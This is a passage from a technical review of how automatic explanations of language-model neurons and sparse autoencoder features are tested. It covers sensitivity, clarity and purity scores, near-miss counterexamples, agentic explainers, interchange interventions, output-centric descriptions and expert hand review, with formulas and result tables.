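The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Most features had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so some of the 82 could have scored low by chance. If every feature fired on 80% of such texts, about 44 of the 1,347 would still score 0.5 or less, but practically none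 would score 0.2 or less.

Low sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written unsuitable texts. Tian and colleagues checked this by having annotators judge 102 examples without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature, the annotators rated 79% "indistinguishable" from the feature's exemplars and only one unrelated. They gave the "indistinguishable" rating to 83% of the texts that did activate the feature. GPT-4.1-mini's texts were therefore suitable, as far as human readers could tell.

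However, this doesn't prove that the features lack consistent rules. The people and GPT-4.1-mini read the same exemplars, and both could overlook a condition for a feature to fire, such as the absence of a certain token. A feature with a subtle rule would then produce the same result as one that fires on an arbitrary subset of a concept. Feature absorption is a known cause that falls between these two cases. For example, a mathematics feature may not fire on algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires instead. A reader who knew about the algebra feature could state this exception to the label "mathematics".

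Average sensitivity was lower for larger dictionaries, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 for Gemma SAEs with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The trend also held for seven other types of SAE. Tian and colleagues included only features that had at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens and that still activated on at least 90% of the shortened excerpts. In the million-feature SAEs, these filters removed 79% of features, including rare ones and ones that depend on longer contexts.

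### Faults of the description and faults of the feature

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, keep the explanation in the test and use several scores to work out what went wrong. Their clarity score is close to Huang and colleagues' test for Type I errors. A language model writes texts from the explanation, and the researchers compare the unit's activations on those texts, $a_c$, with its activations on random natural texts, $a_n$:

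$$\text{clarity} = \lvert\, 2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1 \,\rvert$$

Here $P$ is the share of pairs in which the written text has the higher activation. The formula as printed treats a tie as a loss, so a feature that never fires would get a perfect clarity of 1. The usual convention counts a tie as half a win, which gives such a feature a clarity of 0.

With that convention, if a sparse feature is at zero on all the random texts and fires on a share $p$ of the written ones, then $P = p + (1-p)/2$ and clarity equals $p$, the explanation's precision on the written texts. For a neuron that is active on most texts, clarity measures only whether matching texts tend to activate it more than random ones do.

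Two other scores use natural texts from different levels of activation. A language model rates how clearly each text expresses the concept in the explanation, and the researchers drop the borderline cases. Responsiveness applies the clarity formula to these texts. Purity is an average over all possible activation cut-offs $j$:

$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

The number $p_j$ is the share of texts above the cut-off that express the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of texts expressing the concept that are above the cut-off. Puri and colleagues call these precision and recall, but the names are reversed if the explanation is treated as a prediction of the activations, as they are for Bricken and colleagues' terms. Purity is therefore roughly the explanation's recall, averaged over cut-offs, and high purity means that strong activations seldom occur without the concept.

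One feature fires on the idiom "under someone's belt", but its explanation is just "belt". Clarity is low because most sentences that a model writes about belts don't contain the idiom. Responsiveness and purity are high because the natural texts that activate the feature contain "belt" and few of the others mention belts. Low clarity with high purity therefore suggests an explanation that is too broad for a reasonably coherent feature.

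Low purity is harder to interpret. Puri and colleagues take one feature's low purity as a sign that the feature combines several concepts, since the explanation names the main concept. But they also accept that a feature may respond to unrelated topics if its explanation lists them all, and by that standard the explanation is at fault for omitting the other concepts. In another of their examples, an explanation that is too broad has both low responsiveness and low purity, unlike "belt". The pattern of scores is a useful hint about the cause, but someone still has to read the activating texts.

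The table shows average scores for units in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with 1,000 units for each test. Neuronpedia is a public website with automatic explanations of SAE features. For the faithfulness column, Puri and colleagues scaled each unit's activation up or down and measured the largest increase in the share of the model's continuations that expressed the concept.

| Units | Source of explanations | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
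|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

SAE features had higher purity than neurons but lower clarity. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of features, like the one for "belt", whose explanations came close to the right concept but weren't precise enough to produce activating texts. Clarity was even lower in the larger SAE, which they suggest is because its features are more specific and so harder to put into words. Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity without using explanations and found that it also falls as dictionaries grow, so better wording might not recover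 all of the lost clarity.

Showing the explainer 50 exemplars instead of 5 helped only slightly, raising average clarity for SAE features from 0.56 to 0.60 and purity from 0.67 to 0.71. We would expect this if the missing information is in texts that don't activate the feature.

Puri and colleagues also tested explanations of Llama 3.1 neurons that Choi and colleagues had selected by simulation score. The 10% of explanations with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest, and worse purity.

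The scores depend on the language model that rates the texts. Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for most tests. Its ratings matched those of the stronger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as unrelated to the concept, but on only 79% of those it rated as clear examples. The faithfulness score measures only increases in a concept, so it misses neurons that make the concept less likely.

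### Similar texts that leave the feature silent

For most features, a natural collection contains few near misses, which are sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. This is why "belt" could have high purity. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search for near misses and use them as the negative items when they evaluate an explanation.

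The invented whale feature, which activates only on texts with at least four copies of "whale" and no "Moby", shows how much the choice of silent texts can change a score. Suppose a detection test has ten activating texts and ten silent ones. With random silent texts, a scorer given the explanation "the word 'whale'" gets all 20 right. With similar silent texts that all contain the word, it answers yes to all 20 and gets the ten silent ones wrong. Balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.5, although the feature and the explanation are the same.

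The errors also help an explainer revise its explanation. In the invented collection, the feature does not activate on 70 texts that contain "whale", and 60 of these contain the word fewer than four times. An explainer that compared these texts with the activating ones could revise its explanation to "'whale' at least four times", which correctly excludes those 60. The remaining ten all contain "Moby". Each correction leaves a smaller and more uniform set of errors, so the next missing condition is easier to see.

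Ma and colleagues combine the search with two changes to how they write explanations. They build each explanation from separate components, so that it can cover a feature with several unrelated triggers, and they refine it over several rounds with a tree-based procedure. They report that both changes improve explanations, and that the similar sentences expose biases in existing methods, whose explanations tend to be too broad.

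Testing an explanation on similar texts that don't activate the feature measures only its precision. Such a test can show that the explanation "the word 'whale'" is too broad, but not that the feature also fires on an unrelated word. Precision will be much lower on these texts than on ordinary text, so the two figures aren't comparable. The results depend, too, on how the search defines similarity. If it returned sentences about dolphins for the whale feature, the test would be nearly as easy as one with random texts.

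A language model can write counterexamples that a corpus lacks. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* to test features that seem to respond when a model reasons step by step. They used a language model to search for texts that activate a feature but contain no reasoning, which are failures of recall for the label "reasoning", and for reasoning texts that do not activate it, which are failures of precision. In the version published at ICML, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, the reasoning texts included rewrites of the strongest exemplars that suppressed the feature. The paper concludes that, in the settings it studied, such features can follow simple patterns that tend to occur alongside reasoning.

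Rewriting an input can show that a label is wrong without identifying the condition the label omits. If a rewrite changes 20 words and the feature stops activating, it may have removed a word that activates the feature or added one that suppresses it. Changing one word at a time would distinguish these cases.

### Agents that write their own tests

The methods so far use a fixed set of test texts, at least within each round. An agent (a language model that can use tools and act on the results) can instead choose each test based on the result of the last one. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent for SAE features, with GPT-5 in all its roles.

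The agent starts with a feature's ten strongest exemplars and writes several candidate explanations. To test each candidate, it writes a text, runs the text through the model under study, and reads the feature's activation. If the activation is as strong as predicted, the agent accepts the candidate. If the match is partial, it revises the candidate. If the result contradicts the candidate, the agent tries a different text, and it rejects the candidate only after repeated failures. Finally, it combines the accepted candidates into one explanation, which may list several separate triggers.

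Han and colleagues compared the results with those from Neuronpedia's method, using the same exemplars and GPT-5 for both. They sampled ten features from each of four layers in three models. Their generative accuracy is the share of texts written from the explanation that activate the feature to at least half its highest value in the exemplars. This is precision with a high cut-off. Their predictive accuracy is a simulation score on unseen texts with high, medium and low activations. The table averages each score over the four layers.

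| Model | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy, agent | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy roughly doubled, while predictive accuracy improved much less. Some of the difference may come from the choice of measure. The agent writes texts that should activate the feature, which is what generative accuracy tests. Generative accuracy also doesn't penalise an explanation for being too narrow. For example, "'stop' after 'don't'" would get full marks even if the feature also fired after "won't". Neither measure includes similar texts that don't activate the feature. The averages are also uncertain because there were only 40 features per model.

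Neuronpedia described a feature in Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". The agent found that the feature did not activate on "won't" or "don't", and narrowed the explanation to "can't". The original explanation was too broad, as in Huang and colleagues' example of 2000 and 2001, and the agent needed only a few sentences to find the error.

In another case, Neuronpedia described a Gemma feature as responding to locks and synchronisation in programs that run several tasks at once. The agent tested the sentence "He turned the lock on the door", and the feature did not activate. Han and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the original description was already about programming, so the test confirmed what a careful reader would have assumed.

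Newer agents extend the idea. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) proposes, refines and ranks hypotheses about Gemma 2 2B features. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) keeps separate hypotheses about what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output. It can change the text around a trigger to find when the feature fires, and it saves successful strategies to reuse on other features. But an agent can meet the strictest standard of evidence in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues only if it happens to write hard negatives.

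### Would these tests find a counting or absence rule?

In their published instructions, Han and colleagues ask their agent for at least one hypothesis about what does not activate the feature, but they don't mention counts or suppressors. Whether the agent or any other method would find a rule involving either one unprompted depends on the texts it happens to produce. The table gives likely outcomes for the invented feature that needs four copies of "whale" and the GPT-2 feature that fires at the end of web addresses but not Twitter's.

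| Method | Needs four copies of "whale" | Silent on "twitter.com" |
|---|---|---|
| texts written from the explanation (Huang and colleagues; clarity) | very low precision, cause unknown | slightly lower precision at most |
| texts written from exemplars (Tian and colleagues) | probably no fault visible | probably no fault visible |
| rated natural texts (purity) | probably no fault visible | probably no fault visible |
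| similar silent texts (Ma and colleagues) | fault visible, and texts to compare | fault visible, and texts to compare |
| agent (Han and colleagues) | fault visible, cause possibly found | found only if the agent tries Twitter |

Counting rules should be fairly easy to notice. A language model asked to write sentences that fit the explanation "the word 'whale'" will normally use the word once per sentence, so the feature would not activate on any of the 20 sentences. The explanation's measured precision would be 0, compared with 0.3 in the invented collection. A researcher would know that the explanation was wrong but might blame the feature, because it doesn't activate even though the word is present.

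An agent can investigate further, and it still has exemplars full of references to whales to consult, but it could settle on the wrong answer. If it guessed that the feature responds to passages about whales and wrote a long one, the passage would repeat the word "whale", the feature would fire, and the agent would accept the guess. When the agent's review step calls for more tests, the instructions recommend sentences of three to ten words, which are too short to repeat a word four times naturally or to show that length isn't the cause.

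Tian and colleagues' method would probably miss the rule for a different reason. A model that imitates exemplars that repeat the word "whale" will repeat it too, so the new texts activate the feature. If the repetitions are spread over more than ten tokens, the filter on shortened excerpts removes the feature before the test begins.

Absence rules are harder to find because most texts that fit the explanation do activate the feature. Suppose a feature activates on every web address except Twitter's. If one in 20 addresses that a language model writes is Twitter's, the measured precision is 0.95, and the few failures look like noise. An agent that tries three addresses has a 14% chance of including Twitter's, and it then has to follow up on a single failure among successes. Twitter is an easy case because language models have learned that it is a common site, whereas no one would think of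 testing most of the other tokens in the vocabulary.

Searching for similar texts that don't activate a feature is the most promising of these methods for absence rules, because nobody has to guess the suppressor. Twitter addresses are common and closely resemble other web addresses but don't activate the feature, so the search should return many of them. The search works only if the trigger and the suppressor occur together in the corpus. It would also miss suppressors that only weaken a feature, as Friedman and colleagues' distractors did on average. Any test that counts every activation above zero as a success would miss them too.

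A researcher could also search for suppressors directly by inserting each token of the vocabulary, one at a time, into a text that activates the feature. For GPT-2, that means about 50,000 versions of the text. At 64 tokens each, they total 3.2 million tokens for one feature, more than the 2 million from which Tian and colleagues took the examples for a whole dictionary. That much computation is reasonable for a single feature in a safety monitor but not for a million features, and the search would still miss a suppressor of several tokens.

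## Testing an explanation by changing the feature

The tests so far change the text and measure the unit's activation, so they can't show whether the model uses the information the unit carries. If the model doesn't use it, someone who edits the unit based on its label won't change the output.

### Information carried and information used

Suppose two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, are equal on every natural text, and the model's output is $F = h_2$. Then $h_1$ contains all the information that determines the output, and a regression of the output on $h_1$ has a slope of exactly 1, but raising $h_1$ alone does not change the output.

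More text wouldn't reveal this. Consider another model with the output

$$F_c = h_2 + c\,(h_1 - h_2)$$

Because $h_1 = h_2$ on every text, $F_c$ and $F$ agree on every text for any number $c$. Yet raising $h_1$ by 1 changes $F_c$ by $c$, which may be large, zero or negative. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove more generally that, without further assumptions about the model, no statistic of its observed activations and outputs can determine the effect of pushing the activations in a direction in which they never naturally vary. Unlike Geirhos and colleagues' theorem, which concerned a reader who sees only the extremes of a unit's range, this one holds even for a reader who sees every text.

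The missing information has to come from an intervention or from the model's weights. With the weights, a researcher can compute a gradient, which gives the effect of a very small intervention without carrying it out.

### Swapping a neuron's value between two prompts

Huang and colleagues test causal claims with an interchange intervention, which copies a neuron's activation from one prompt into another. They illustrate it with the explanation "years" and the template "The year after Y is".

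1. The researchers choose a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", and a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is". The model must already answer both correctly, with 2024 and 2001.
2. They run the source prompt and record the neuron's activation at a chosen token.
3. They run the base prompt, but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. All other inputs to the computation still come from the prompt about 2023.
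4. They read the answer. If the neuron supplies the year that the model uses, the answer should now be 2001. If it is still 2024, or something else, the neuron doesn't play that role in this task.

Let $M(s)$ be the model's answer to the source prompt $s$, and $M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b)$ its answer to the base prompt $b$ with the copied activation. The explanation holds as a causal claim if, for every pair of prompts,

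$$M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b) = M(s)$$

The success rate is the share of pairs for which this is true. Huang and colleagues wrote two tasks for each of six concepts, which together cover about 80,000 (27%) of OpenAI's explanations. The table shows one task per concept.

| Concept | Share of explanations | Prompt | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| numbers | 13% | "The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (" | 3.2 |
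| verbs | 9% | "They play piano every day, so I believe last night they also" | played |
| locations | 4% | "The capital of Canada is" | Ottawa |
| names of people | 1% | "Alice didn't come because" | she |
| time expressions | 0.3% | "Yesterday was Wednesday, February 1st 2020. Today is" | Thursday |
| plurals | 0.1% | "We saw the trees, which" | were |

Each task had 256 pairs of prompts. Testing a concept requires more than one task because neurons with the same label can have different functions. For example, a neuron in the first layer might detect numbers and one in a middle layer might compare them, but an explainer would label both "numerical values".

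Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect, so they swapped groups of neurons, from the top 1% of a layer up to the whole layer. They ranked the neurons in three ways: by the explanations and their scores, at random, and by whether they fired strongly on the concept's tokens in the test prompts and weakly on the other tokens.

Editing neurons chosen by their activation on the test prompts succeeded far more often than editing neurons chosen by their explanations or at random. On most tasks, choosing by explanation worked about as well as choosing at random. The exception was tasks involving numbers, where explanations beat random choice but still did much worse than activation.

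The comparison with the activation ranking is somewhat unfair to the explanations, since that ranking used the test prompts themselves. The comparison with random choice has a different weakness. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, so if 0.1% of labels are about plurals, an average layer has about six neurons with such labels. The top 1% of the layer, 64 neurons, would then consist mostly of neurons with other labels. This can't explain the results for verbs and locations, because an average layer has hundreds of neurons with those labels.

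### Whether a neuron is the right unit

One reply to these results is that single neurons are too small a unit for the test. Suppose 200 neurons each contribute an equal part of the signal for a year. Swapping one of them moves the signal 0.5% of the way from 2023 to 2000, and the model still answers 2024. Each neuron would fail the test on its own, even if the label "years" were correct for all 200 and the model used every one.

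Huang and colleagues' own results support this reply. Swapping every neuron in a layer changed the answers in all tasks, most clearly in the first layer. In the middle and later layers, they had to swap several consecutive layers together. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the effect, but 20% is still 1,280 neurons. The researchers conclude that individual neurons are not the best unit for understanding causal effects.

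But this reply only partly defends the explanations. If the labels identified the neurons that jointly represent a concept, swapping those neurons together should have worked better than swapping random ones, but it didn't for verbs and locations.

Later work gives mixed evidence about whether changing a single neuron affects a model's output. Puri and colleagues found that amplifying neurons had almost no effect in their faithfulness test, but Arora and colleagues changed most answers about state capitals by rescaling one neuron. Researchers therefore can't assume that a given neuron will have an effect.

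### Describing a feature by the tokens it promotes

If exemplars reveal little about a unit's effect, an explainer can start from the effect instead. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this.

The cheaper one, vocabulary projection, needs no text. A language model's last step multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix $W_U$ to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply this step directly to the feature's direction $d$:

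$$w = W_U \, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(d)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model performs just before this step. The largest entries of $w$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes, and the smallest to those it suppresses. GPT-4o mini, the explainer, receives the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens and writes a description. The projection works worse for features in early layers because it ignores all the layers between the feature and the output.

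The other method, token change, includes those layers. The researchers run the model on 32 short random prompts, once normally and once with the feature held at a high value. They average the change in each token's logit over all prompts and positions, and give the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most.

The blog version of *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes a Gemma 2 2B feature that activates most on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and promotes tokens such as "day", "week" and "year". The activating words suggest a label about events, while the promoted tokens suggest one about time. Together they suggest that the feature helps to complete phrases such as "election year" and "inauguration day". Another feature activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade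 war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the model being studied continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", while the researchers held the feature at each of four values. They did the same with two randomly chosen features. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of continuations best matched the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

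The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed. The SAE features come from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

| Source of the description | Gemma 2 SAE features: input, output | Llama 3.1 SAE features: input, output | Llama 3.1 neurons: input, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong exemplars | 56.6, 49.2 | 30.3, 71.8 | 85.6, 36.9 |
| vocabulary projection | 50.1, 56.5 | 18.2, 64.2 | 71.2, 45.8 |
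| token change | 44.7, 54.9 | 21.4, 72.0 | 74.0, 43.8 |
| one description from all three kinds of data | 66.6, 64.9 | 36.0, 71.2 | 86.2, 41.8 |
| the three descriptions joined together | 57.7, 66.9 | 28.5, 75.4 | 84.9, 44.6 |

The gap between describing what activates a feature and describing its effects is clearest for the neurons. Descriptions based on exemplars passed the input test 85.6% of the time but were barely better than chance on the output test. Using simulation to choose the best of several candidate descriptions raised the input score to 89.8% but the output score to only 39%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite a finding by Paulo and colleagues that several input-based scores correlate negatively with an intervention-based one.

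Combining the sources helped most with the Gemma features. A single description based on all the data scored 10 points higher on inputs and almost 16 points higher on outputs than one based on exemplars alone. The benefit is less general than the paper's summary suggests. For the Llama neurons, vocabulary projection alone had the best output score. For the Llama SAE features, exemplars beat vocabulary projection on outputs and matched token change.

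Some of the gain may also come from how the tests work. Token change and the output test both amplify the feature, so descriptions from token change have an advantage on that test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to hit a trigger. The judge only has to distinguish the feature from two random ones, so a vague description can pass. For example, "sport" would probably be enough for a feature that promotes only tennis terms.

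The researchers also compared the descriptions from exemplars and from vocabulary projection for 100 Gemma features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. They judged 41% of the pairs similar. In 23%, the projection gave a more general version of the same concept. In another 23%, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear relation. So more than a third of the descriptions from exemplars were correct but gave little idea of the feature's effect. *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a post about explanations of 50 features, lists output-centric features as one type of failure, because the explainer did not examine the promoted tokens.

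Output descriptions can also help researchers find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features that had never activated on Neuronpedia's text collection and tried sentences and token sequences based on the descriptions. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream and 9% of those from feed-forward layers. But most of the successful prompts contained just one token after the start-of-text marker, so they may not resemble anything the features respond to in normal use.

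### How far activations predict effects

Guo and colleagues also measured the gap between association and effect in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Their 11 tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and simple addition. They tested whether a feature's activation rising and falling with some behaviour is good evidence that the feature affects it. Many written explanations rest on this kind of evidence, but the study didn't test the explanations themselves.

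In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method that ranks features by association with the answer selected 39 features. Removing the feature ranked first hardly changed the probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the model's activations only a quarter as much. The researchers chose this example as an illustration after seeing their overall results, so it is not a typical case.

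For the general comparison, they made two predictions of each intervention's effect. The observational prediction starts from $\beta$, the slope of a regression of the answer's log-probability on the feature's activation. The other prediction uses the gradient. If $H$ stands for the activations, $F(H)$ for the log-probability of the answer and $\Delta(H)$ for the change that the intervention makes, the predicted effect is the average over prompts

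$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

For features selected by association, the measured effect of a small change, $\alpha$, was typically only 2.8% to 4.6% of the size of the slope, $\beta$. For features selected for their large slopes, the slopes were 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effects, depending on the model. Selecting for large slopes exaggerates the gap, but the gap is also large for features selected by association. It arises partly because $\beta$ includes the influence of everything that tends to change along with the feature in real prompts, whereas an intervention changes the feature alone.

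The gradient correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91% to 97% of cases where removal had any effect. The regression did so in only 17% to 35%. Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as an error, so figures below 50% don't necessarily mean that activations point the wrong way. In three of the four models, the regression predicted practically no effect for about a third of the removals that did have one. Almost none of the features removed in these cases fired at the prompt's last token, the only token the regression used.

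Association was also a poor guide to which feature has the largest effect. In 28 comparisons across the four models, the gradient picked the feature with the largest measured effect 16 times, the association ranking picked it three times, and the size of $\beta$ picked it once. Guo and colleagues still consider association useful for finding candidate features, and their results don't show that a label misdescribes the inputs. But a reader can't infer the size of a feature's effect, or often its direction, from how closely its activation follows the behaviour.

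### Effects that change with the prompt

Both output-centric methods assume that a feature promotes roughly the same tokens wherever it fires. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this on three kinds of SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They removed a feature in many different prompts and recorded the change in every token's logit. Let $\Delta_i$ be the list of changes in prompt $i$. The consistency over $n$ prompts is the average similarity in direction between pairs of lists:

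$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne k} \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_k}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert \, \lVert \Delta_k \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that removing the feature always changes the same tokens in the same proportions. Few features behaved this way. Features linked to facts, such as a city's country, more often had effects with some structure, though usually along several directions. Features that were active throughout tasks such as copying mostly had scattered effects. Hoang and colleagues selected the two groups by different procedures, which may explain part of the difference.

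Scattered effects can still be strong. In one task, the model had to find the trigger words in a list and give the label that the prompt had assigned to them. Removing nine selected features together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing the matched ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although the smallest drop was only 4.3 points.

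A list of promoted tokens can't describe a feature that promotes different tokens in different prompts. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logit of whichever word the model should copy, and that word is different in each of 1,000 prompts. Token change would average the effect on each word across all the prompts, giving 0.002, and the list it gave the explainer would be mostly noise. "Promotes the word that came next last time" would be a short and accurate description, but an explainer would have to see each prompt together with the effect in that prompt to write it.

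### What a failed intervention proves

When changing a feature doesn't have the predicted effect, the explanation may be wrong only about what the feature causes, and still correctly describe the inputs that activate it. For example, the label "years" may still be useful to someone who wants to detect years in the input, though it would mislead someone who wants to change how the model handles them.

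The unit may also matter only together with others. Suppose the model gives the right answer whenever a total is at least 2, and four units each add 1 to it. Removing any one of them leaves 3, so each seems irrelevant when tested alone, but removing three changes the answer. Later layers could also compensate for the change. Removing units in groups can reveal shared roles, as in Hoang and colleagues' experiment. They note, however, that their result doesn't mean that every feature in the group is necessary.

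An intervention can also be too weak to have a visible effect, or so strong that it pushes the model into states that no text produces. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore set the strength by how much it altered the model's next-token probabilities. When they roughly doubled that target for 800 features, the scores were similar but the text became more degenerate. Even at their normal setting, two of the four values were negative, which an SAE feature with a ReLU never reaches. Guo and colleagues found that gradients predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all features at the highest activation observed in real prompts. At five times that level, the measured effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. A strong intervention may therefore provide little evidence of what a feature does at its usual values.

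Interchange interventions partly avoid this problem because they copy a value that the neuron really takes. But the combination of values is still unusual, since one neuron has its value for 2000 while the rest of the model is processing 2023.

The experiment may also be faulty. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a program that tested features by pushing them in the positive direction. In one small test model, the matching feature pointed the opposite way, so the push drove the output below zero and a ReLU set it to zero. The program therefore reported an effect of exactly 0.0 for a feature that did have one. A positive control guards against such errors. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the control was swapping whole layers. This did change the answers, so a broken procedure can't explain the failures with single neurons.

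## What experts find when they check explanations by hand

Each test described so far measures one property of an explanation, such as its precision or how well it predicts the effect of an intervention. An expert who reviews explanations by hand can consider several properties together, and can reject a label that is accurate but too long to use. These reviews are small because they take time, and their results depend on the reviewer's judgement.

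### Nineteen failures in fifty explanations

In a post, Parkhamchuk and Payne reviewed explanations of the first 50 features of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Delphi, EleutherAI's automatic labelling software, generated the explanations using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

To pass, an explanation had to meet all five criteria. It had to cover most of the feature's activations, take no more than two short sentences, stay accurate on edge cases and weaker activations, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the output. Of the 50 explanations, 19 (38%) failed.

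| Fault | Explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| too broad or too narrow | 7 | long lists of tokens for feature 20, with no mention of paragraph breaks |
| describes the inputs of an output-centric feature | 7 | input patterns for feature 11, which anticipates a next token related to applications |
| factually wrong | 2 | "short substrings" for feature 36, which fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words for feature 44, where 14 were enough to describe times and dates in event announcements |

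How serious the 38% is depends on what the explanations are for. Only nine (18%) were wrong about the inputs that activate the feature. Someone who wants to edit features would also count the seven that omitted an effect on the output, bringing the total to 32%. The other three were accurate but hard to read.

Tian and colleagues used "sensitivity" for a property of features, not of their explanations, and found that most features scored well. The post calls the first type of fault in explanations a lack of sensitivity, and incorrectly cites Tian and colleagues as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity.

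The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so the first 50 are probably close to a random sample. With only 50 features, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 26% to 52%. The sample also covers only one layer, one model and one explainer. Parkhamchuk and Payne applied their own criteria, and other reviewers might have been stricter or more lenient.

### Why careful explanations scored lower

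Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to correct these faults. It can read texts from all levels of activation, write sentences to test a hypothesis, look up the tokens that a feature promotes, and amplify the feature while the model writes. For a feature about recorded evidence, it wrote sentences about music videos to check whether the word "video" alone activated the feature, and found that it didn't.

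Interpretability researchers also explained features using Neuronpedia, where they could test their own prompts and amplify features. The table compares explanations from all three sources on 27 features. The embedding score measures whether an explanation is closer in meaning to texts that activate the feature than to other texts. It compares numerical summaries of their meaning, so no scorer has to apply the explanation to the texts.

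| Source of the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The post's summary compares the experts' detection score of 58% with average scores of 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. On matching measures, the experts were 27 points behind Delphi in detection and 16 points behind on average. The agent's slightly lower average means little, since it and Delphi each scored best on 13 features.

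A more careful explanation can score lower. For one feature, Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert explanation scored 59%, though it specified that the feature fires on "so" in "so far", on "thus" in "thus far" and on "to" in "to date".

Any text that contains "so far" fits both explanations, so a scorer that applied them correctly would give the same answer under either one. Its answers could differ only on texts with "thus far" or "to date", which few random texts contain. The score should therefore have stayed high even if the expert had been wrong about both phrases. The scorer, again Claude Haiku 4.5, almost certainly misapplied the longer explanation. If half of the test texts activated the feature and the scorer made no mistakes on the rest, a score of 59% means that it recognised only 18% of the activating texts.

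Other cases are less clear. An expert's explanation of feature 7, that it responds to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. A useless explanation should score about 50%, so the scorer must have been systematically wrong. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the explanation was accurate in manual tests. For feature 11, the expert's explanation described what the feature anticipates and scored 55%, while Delphi's scored 85.5%. To use the expert's explanation in a detection test, the scorer has to work out which words might come next at each point in the text.

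Parkhamchuk and Payne take the results as weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores. Strong activations often look tidy, but the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. Many features may therefore have no clean description. To support this, they group the 27 features by concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its most common token.

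| Concentration | Features | Best score by any method | Delphi | Agent | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0.5 | 5 | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% | 70.0% |
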